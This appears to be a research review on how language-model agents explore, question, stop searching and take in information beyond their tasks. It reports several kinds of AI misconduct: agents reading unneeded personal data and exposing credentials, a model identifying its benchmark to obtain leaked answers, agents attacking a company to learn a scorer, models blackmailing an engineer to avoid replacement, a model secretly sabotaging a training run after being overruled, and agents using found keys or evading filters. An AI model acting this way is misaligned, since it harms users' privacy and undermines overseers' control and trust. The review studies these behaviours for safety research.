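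*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that when current language-model agents try different things, they are drawing different samples from a fixed distribution rather than exploring out of curiosity. A curious agent would keep a predictive model of its surroundings, improve it with what it observed, and use it to decide what to investigate next.

### Trying unfamiliar options

Researchers often study exploration with bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler at a row of slot machines. Suppose one button always yields 0.6, and a new button is equally likely to yield 0.9 every time or 0.1 every time. The new button yields 0.5 on average, so an agent with one press left should avoid it. With ten presses left, the agent should try the new button first, because although that press yields 0.1 less on average than the old button,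 it gives the agent an even chance of earning an extra 0.3 on each of the other nine. This raises its expected total from 6 to 7.25.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model 50 presses on a set of buttons. They compared the models with the upper confidence bound rule, which adds a bonus to each button's average payoff, with larger bonuses for buttons pressed less often, and picks the button with the highest total. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger models 65%. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried only 45%. The models tended to settle early on the best button they had found.

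The largest model often failed to act on a correct calculation. When asked to apply the benchmark rule, it identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button it had tried so far. When made to try every button at the start, it came close to the benchmark, so its main weakness was exploring rather than using results. Reinforcement learning helped the smallest model explore, and an extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%.

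Newer models differ in how much they explore. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave models three options whose names were either helpful or misleading. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried nearly all of them in both cases. Qwen3-32B tried only one when the names were helpful, and its regret, a measure of lost payoff, was 0. When the names were misleading, it tried 1.7 options on average and its regret rose to 0.79.

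*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tested how five models use noisy measurements before making a final pick. It divided each model's loss into exploration and selection. Exploration accounted for more of the loss for both GPT-6.1 Sol (0.93 against 0.16) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70 against 0.38). The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or set it to the minimum, so the results may understate what the models can do.

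People and language models explore differently in at least one simple game. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), two options had the same chance of a reward. People divided their choices about equally between them. DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 almost always chose the option labelled X first, and early wins kept them choosing it. With the least random settings, they switched after only 3% to 9% of losses. More random settings made them switch more often but did not make them explore skilfully. When one option was better, Gemini 2.5 chose it 98% of the time with the least random settings and 65% with the most random.

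### Asking the right questions

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, compared people and models in a cooperative version of the game Battleship. A captain searches for ships hidden on an 8-by-8 grid with up to 40 shots and 15 yes-or-no questions, and a partner who sees the whole board answers. A program can score a question by checking it against many boards that fit what the captain knows. If p is the probability that the true answer is yes, and ε is the probability that the partner gets the answer wrong, the expected information gain is

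H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε),

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a yes-or-no event with probability x. If ε is 0.1, a question that is equally likely to have either answer gains 0.53 bits. A question with a 10% chance of a true yes gains 0.21 bits, and one whose true answer the captain already knows gains nothing.

Llama-4-Scout, a small model, gained nothing from 18.5% of its questions, and GPT-4o gained nothing from 14.6%. The 42 human players and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions. They also asked about eight questions per game and saved some for later, while the two weaker models asked 14 or 15. But people did not generally ask the most informative questions possible.

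When Grand and colleagues had the weaker models draft several questions and ask the one with the highest expected gain, wasted questions almost disappeared, but the models' play barely improved. It improved greatly when a program also chose where to shoot and decided whether to ask or shoot by comparing the best chance of a hit now with the best chance after one more answer. With all this help, both models beat people in more than 80% of matched games. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes a similar failure to use information, in which agents regularly found solutions that researchers had planted in their environments and then ignored them.

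Information gain does not measure whether an answer matters to a decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this with 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent has incomplete records and can question an operator who knows the missing facts. For each fact, a program finds the safest plan for an agent that doesn't know whether the fact holds, then calculates how far that plan could fall short of the best one, which is called the minimax regret. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so it may rank facts differently from the value of information. But both measures are zero for the same facts, because the regret is zero only when one plan is best whether or not the fact holds.

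The tasks pair facts that matter with similar ones that don't. In one, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't. The table shows the loss for four models' first plans, where 0 means the best possible plan and 1 means a plan that nobody could carry out.

| Model | Questions per task | Average loss when it had to ask | Average loss when told everything |
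|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Missing information hurt every model's performance more than its planning mistakes did. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The other three models learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar facts that didn't, so they showed only a weak preference for useful information. This preference disappeared on most of the larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions in each of those tasks and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. People played the operator but never the planner, so the study does not show whether they would have asked better questions.

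### Knowing when to stop

An example in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) shows how much an agent can lose by searching too long. Two versions of a model had to choose among 14 candidates and could pay to inspect each one. Both found the candidate they would choose, worth about 93, within the first few inspections. The original version still inspected all 14, paid 134 and finished with a loss of about 41. The version with further training stopped after eight inspections, paid 27 and finished with a gain of about 66.

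Training can encourage needless searching when developers reward an agent only for correct answers, because extra searches don't lower the reward. *SAAS* (2026) reports that agents trained this way do search too much. Its own training method, which encourages a search only when the result is likely to help, reduced the rate of questions with needless searches by about 39%.

Even with permission to stop searching, some small models choose the wrong time to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that kept querying sources after judging their results useless. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B that it could answer without evidence, it stopped earlier, but when it stopped depended little on what it had found. In one set of questions, the source failed three times and then recovered, and the model answered 55% of these questions before it had seen any real result.

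An agent that searches too much resembles a person who pays for useless information, but the causes may differ. People in the lottery experiment seemed to dislike waiting in uncertainty. A search agent may not have learned when to stop because its training did not penalize searching.

### Where more capable models still go wrong

Some faults shrink as models improve. The smallest Gemma 2 model tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its record, up to 96% of the time even when that button gave little reward. The largest did this only 14% of the time, though it still explored too little. GPT-5 asked few pointless questions in Battleship, unlike GPT-4o, and GPT-6.1 Sol had a loss of only 0.18 on the easiest planning tasks. The larger planning tasks show that choosing relevant questions remains hard when there are many possible ones.

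A more capable model can also do worse at recognising information it should avoid. For *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) wrote 60 short stories in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change what happened, but whatever it has read stays true. In one story, a dance troupe has probably left its dragon head behind, and the agent can go back and put it on the van. The agent should read the notice that names the right parade gate, but not the photo taken after the van left. If the photo shows the head still in the hall, the agent can no longer put it on the van. Looking at the photo lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

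The table gives the results for the 30 stories in which one record was better left unread. The best possible strategy, which an exact solver calculated, would have succeeded 91% of the time.

| Model | Read the harmful record | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% |

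Sonnet is larger than Haiku but read the harmful record twice as often. It also wrote less before acting, which may partly explain the difference, though Zhang did not control for this. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading was harmless, and after reading a harmful record they usually recognised that it had blocked the change they needed. A note under every record, warning that reading it could make some changes impossible, cut their harmful reading to between 1% and 6%, and they still read the records they needed. The models could therefore work out the danger, but often did not until reminded.

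Models also skip checks that could reveal a danger. If an agent would otherwise go ahead, halving either the probability of the danger or the loss it would cause should halve the value of checking. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found that the severity of the danger and the cost of the check strongly affected whether models checked. Changing the probability changed how often they checked by at most 21 percentage points, although probability featured most heavily in their written expected-value reasoning.

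The study found little sign that the models skipped these checks because they preferred not to know, although the behavior resembles the human habit of avoiding bad news. The effort of checking, and what the models stood to lose from a bad finding, explained their choices better. By contrast, people who give up $10 to avoid a free test result are not saving themselves any effort.

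## What current agents look up beyond their task

Language-model agents often fail to find facts that would improve their plans. They also take in information that their tasks do not require. An agent may do this to check its work, raise its score or pursue some further goal. It may also be following a habit from training that does not help it.

### A narrow route in every case

In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 1,182 everyday tasks in 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and education. The tasks used invented records, and nobody tried to trick the agents. Each agent had the same eight tools and up to six steps. It could complete every task without seeing any personal data it didn't need.

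In one case, a hospital user asks for a patient's glucose level and HbA1c, another measure of blood sugar. The agent can request those two fields by name or type an asterisk to get the whole record, which includes the patient's national identity number and home address. In other cases, the unneeded data is in a neighbouring file, an older record, a second version of the requested report or a document labelled confidential.

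The researchers decided what each task required before they tested any model. They counted an item as necessary only if an agent could not complete the task correctly without it. The table shows how often each agent took in unnecessary personal data.

| Model | Tasks completed | Cases with out-of-scope data | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 6.77% | 5.5–8.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.3% | 10.58% | 9.0–12.5% |
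| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 15.99% | 14.0–18.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.5% | 18.36% | 16.3–20.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.44% | 26.9–32.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.0% | 21.07% | 18.8–23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.22% | 45.4–51.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8% | 27.75% | 25.3–30.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.56% | 18.4–23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 51.95% | 49.1–54.8% |

These rates do not measure how often agents over-acquire in ordinary use, because the researchers put something sensitive within reach in every case. Their definition of a necessary item also excludes anything that would only confirm an answer or add context, though such information can have value.

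For example, one user asks for a scholarship report, and a spreadsheet with the same name contains details of the student's psychiatric treatment. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the report contains an error that would do 10 units of harm, and that the spreadsheet would reveal it. Opening the spreadsheet is then worth 0.5 units, so an agent that valued the student's privacy at less than that would open it.

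Claude Sonnet 4 left the sensitive fact out of its answer in nearly two thirds of the cases where it took in out-of-scope data, although it usually revealed the fact when the researchers asked a pointed follow-up question. The extra data therefore added little to most answers, but the agent could not always have known this before looking.

### Do more capable agents take in more?

Agents that completed more tasks tended to take in more out-of-scope data. The rank correlation between completion rate and out-of-scope rate was 0.818, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The weaker models' failures do not explain the pattern, because among completed tasks alone the out-of-scope rate was 7.6% for Llama 3.2 3B and 53.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.

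However, the sample is only ten models from four families. Even if we treat the models as independent, a rough 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.4 to 0.95. Much of the correlation comes from the three smallest models, which have the three lowest rates in both columns. Among the other seven, the correlation is only 0.46, which could easily arise by chance in such a small group.

GPT-5.1 is the clearest exception. It completed more tasks than any model except Claude Sonnet 4, but took in out-of-scope data less often than GPT-4.1 or Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took in such data slightly less often than Claude Sonnet 4, though it also completed fewer tasks. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them several times.

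A capable agent may also make more calls in its six steps, and each call is another chance to take in information it doesn't need. Comparing rates per call would show how much of the trend this explains. Either way, the trend is weak evidence for the convergence thesis, because the thesis concerns useful information, and a patient's home address doesn't help an agent that only has to report a glucose level.

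### The easy request and the cheap precaution

A broad request is often easier to write than a narrow one. An agent can request every field with an asterisk, but to request specific fields it must know their names, which may take an extra step. An agent that wanted only to finish quickly might therefore request a whole record, including an address it had no interest in.

This explanation fits the 218 cases about record fields better than the cases about separate files. When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4 to email a colleague a project update, the model also opened a file whose name indicated that it contained server passwords. But a single broad search can also return other people's records. While checking one person's loan application, the same model came across another applicant's immigration status.

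An agent may also look things up as a precaution. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, describe the trade-off with a simple formula. Let θ be the agent's credence that the task requires a particular look-up, c⁻ the cost of omitting one that it does require, and c⁺ the cost of making one that it doesn't. The agent should make the look-up when θc⁻ is greater than (1 − θ)c⁺, or equivalently when

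θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺).

If skipping a necessary look-up is nine times as bad as making a needless one, the agent should look up anything that has more than a 10% chance of being necessary. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%. A user who doesn't get her bank balance will complain, but she may never notice that the agent also read her card details. An agent whose training reflected only such complaints would have a very low threshold.

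The researchers tested seven models from Chinese developers on 720 requests, with six tools available for each. They wrote a precise, a moderate and a vague version of each request, all requiring the same tools. The models made almost no extra calls for the precise versions, but called about 2.7 times as many tools as necessary for the vague ones. The formula predicts this increase, because a vague request makes it seem that more look-ups might be relevant. A simpler explanation is that models call any tool whose description resembles the request. To test whether models weigh the downsides of a call, researchers could make needless calls more harmful, for instance by telling the agent that each look-up sends the customer an alert.

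People judged 340 of the extra calls and considered 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. They wanted none of the extra calls for precise requests and 15.6% of those for vague ones, so some of the excess was a reasonable guess at what the user meant. The researchers also used fixed rules to sort all the extra calls by type. Half explored information closely related to the request, 21% anticipated a later need and 20% completed a set. Only 9% confirmed something, so careful checking seems to account for only a small part of the excess.

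On moderate and vague requests, four of the models called 2.28 times as many tools as necessary. Asking them to justify each planned call raised this ratio to 2.42, but asking them to remove calls they could not justify lowered it to 1.74. This suggests that they had no strong use for much of the information from the extra calls.

Newer models take in more information than older ones in some comparisons and less in others. DeepSeek V4 Pro called 2.39 times as many tools as necessary. DeepSeek V3 called 1.18 times as many, but it also missed more of the tools it needed. In *PrivacyPeek*, the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models had lower rates than the older ones.

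### Habits, boundaries and ways to test them

Over-acquisition, like needless searching, could be a habit left by training that rewards only the result. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports agents' related tendency to choose tools with more access when a more limited tool would do the whole job. Further training greatly reduced this tendency, which would fit a learned habit, but the paper does not establish the cause.

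Telling an agent what it is authorised to do can sometimes change its behaviour. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on harmless tasks. The agent never went beyond what the user had authorised when the prompt stated those limits, but it did so 17.1% of the time when they removed that statement. The figure includes actions that changed or deleted files, as well as look-ups.

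*SNARE* (2026), which generates scenarios designed to bring out such behaviour, found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks. In one, a user asked four agents only to move an old database to a new structure, and all four exposed the passwords or keys of a live system. The agents needed those credentials for the work but could have used them without displaying them, so an agent can mishandle a secret even when it needs it.

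The possible reasons for a look-up lead to different predictions about what would stop it.

| Reason for the look-up | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| The broad request is easier to write | Making the narrow request easier |
| The task might require the fact | Telling the agent that it does not |
| The fact might raise the agent's score | Convincing the agent that nobody will score its work |
| Training has made the look-up a habit | New training, though perhaps not a change of circumstances |
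| The fact serves a further goal | Making the fact useless for that goal |

An instruction to protect privacy does not separate these reasons well. The agent may infer from it that the task doesn't require the fact, and also that someone will penalise the agent for reading it. When Zhang, Han and colleagues added an instruction listing protected types of information, such as health and financial records, the rate fell from 20.56% to 11.77% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.22% to 36.47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate stayed above half its original level for all five models they tested this way.

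### Which test is this?

An agent may also look for facts about a test it is taking. BrowseComp tests web research with short questions whose answers are hard to find. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that Anthropic's model recognised during the test that it was being evaluated. The model then identified the test and obtained correct answers in a way the test's designers had not intended.

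In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the model's BrowseComp scores after an improved check found more unintended solutions. It made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the multi-agent version of the test, Anthropic removed the leaked answers and reran the affected questions. In the single-agent version, it marked the newly flagged answers wrong.

| Model and version of the test | Solutions flagged by the new check | Correct when run again | Change in score |
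|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | Not run again | 83.97% to 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 8 | 86.81% to 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | Not run again | 74.72% to 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 5 | 82.62% to 82.07% |

The corrections to Opus 4.6's scores imply that the test has roughly 1,250 questions, so the model's 11 flagged solutions cover less than 1% of them. That count does not measure how often the model identified the test. A model can also come across a leaked answer while searching for something else.

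The second attempts give a rough idea of what the unintended solutions were worth. Opus 4.6 could still answer 8 of its 11 questions without them, so the solutions added about 0.27 correct answers per question. Sonnet 4.6 could answer only 5 of its 11, so they added about 0.55. The samples are small, and a second attempt can also succeed or fail by chance.

An agent that has found good leads through ordinary search gains little from asking which test it is in, but one that has run out of leads may gain a great deal. If models asked mainly after long failure, this would suggest that they ask to help find the answer. If they asked just as often on easy questions, a habit from training would be a more likely explanation.

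Identifying the test could help an agent answer the question, which was its assigned task, and also raise its score. Researchers could tell these two goals apart by using questions whose official answers are wrong. After seeing the official answer, an agent that wanted to help the user would still report what it believed to be true, while one that wanted a high score would repeat the official answer.

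In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers at METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, as part of a wider effort to trick it.

Some facts about a test would help an honest agent too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on a set of extremely difficult hacking problems, the model often reasoned about being tested or graded, and much of this reasoning was about whether the problems were impossible by design. Knowing this could help an agent that wanted only a high score decide whether to look for a shortcut, but it could also help an honest agent decide when to stop and report failure.

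OpenAI found that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, speculated about contacting other agents in 43% of a sample of attempts at the same problems. GPT-6 Astra did so in under 4% and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%.

### A secret in the inbox

The best-known experiments on leverage, which Anthropic published in 2025 under the name "agentic misalignment", gave the agent the compromising fact. In the main scenario, a model handles email for a fictional company. It learns from the messages that the company is about to replace it and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead.

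Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Willison reports that models from every developer at least sometimes did harmful things, such as blackmailing someone or leaking secrets to competitors, when this was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.

The experimenters put the secret where the model would read it while working, so the results are evidence that models will sometimes use leverage, but not that they will search for it. To test for searching, researchers could put the engineer's private messages in a folder the models don't need for their task, and tell only some of the models about the replacement. They could also include the private messages of a colleague who has no say in the replacement.

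Suppose models open the engineer's folder 30% of the time when they face replacement and 10% of the time otherwise, and open the colleague's folder 10% of the time in either case. The extra 20 percentage points would suggest that the threat led them to look for something to use against the engineer. If the threat raised both rates equally, a general search for ways to avoid replacement would be a better explanation.

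It is also unclear how much the blackmail reflects a model's goals. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute it largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think the model took the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as a fictional AI might. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

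*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) more broadly criticizes research on AI scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that conflict with what people want. It compares this research to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, which relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a strong theory. The blackmail scenario is open to similar doubts, because it offers one secret and one obvious use for it. Comparing many versions of the scenario, including some where the secret would not help, would provide better evidence.

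The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail anyone in this test. However, Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but the model still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios.

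Their own experiments show that the kind of training matters. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on examples in which an AI avoided such behaviour reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well.

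### Looking for a way around a decision

A follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), contains a clearer example of searching. It placed 12 newer models in a fictional AI laboratory, where the model reads that the project leader has overruled its ethical objection to a planned training run. In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the run would attract attention. It then inspected the training software, found a way to make the run ineffective and used it without telling anyone.

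Gemini interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times secretly. Kimi K2.6 took one secret action in 20 runs, and the other ten models took none in 200 runs. Many of the models sometimes interfered openly, by pausing the run or by changing it and telling the team.

In that transcript, Gemini used what it learned about the software to thwart its overseers' decision, so the search served a goal that conflicted with its assigned task. But the scenario supplied that goal through messages describing the model's earlier objections. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produced striking failures and refined this one partly by testing it on Gemini. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini remarked that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model, but too few to rank the models.

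A control version could give the model the same software to inspect but leave out the objections. If the model examined the software as closely, the inspection would look more like ordinary preparation for the job. If it did so mainly when it disagreed with the run, a conflicting goal would be the better explanation.

### Newer models at work

Developers also monitor what their models do in realistic work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had the model produce the next turn of each, with another model simulating the tools. An automated monitor rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

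| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Signs in its reasoning that it suspected a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra received fewer flags than its predecessor overall, but more for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked it to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

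OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to treat anything the user has not clearly forbidden as allowed. That fits the Slack case, since the messages could have helped explain the duplicates. The flags are weaker evidence about motives in general, because the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, where OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information.

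Anthropic gives a similar explanation in its system card for Claude Opus 5. Its monitoring found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and served the user's task rather than an independent goal. The figure can't be compared with OpenAI's because the two companies counted different behaviours in different kinds of work.

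Neither set of figures measures needless reading the way *PrivacyPeek* does. A monitor looking for serious breaches might not flag an agent that read a patient's address along with the glucose level. Credentials deserve more attention than most unneeded facts because they can help with many goals, including ones unrelated to the current task. Researchers could test whether an agent wants credentials for later by checking whether it looks for them on tasks it can already complete, and whether it saves the ones it doesn't use.
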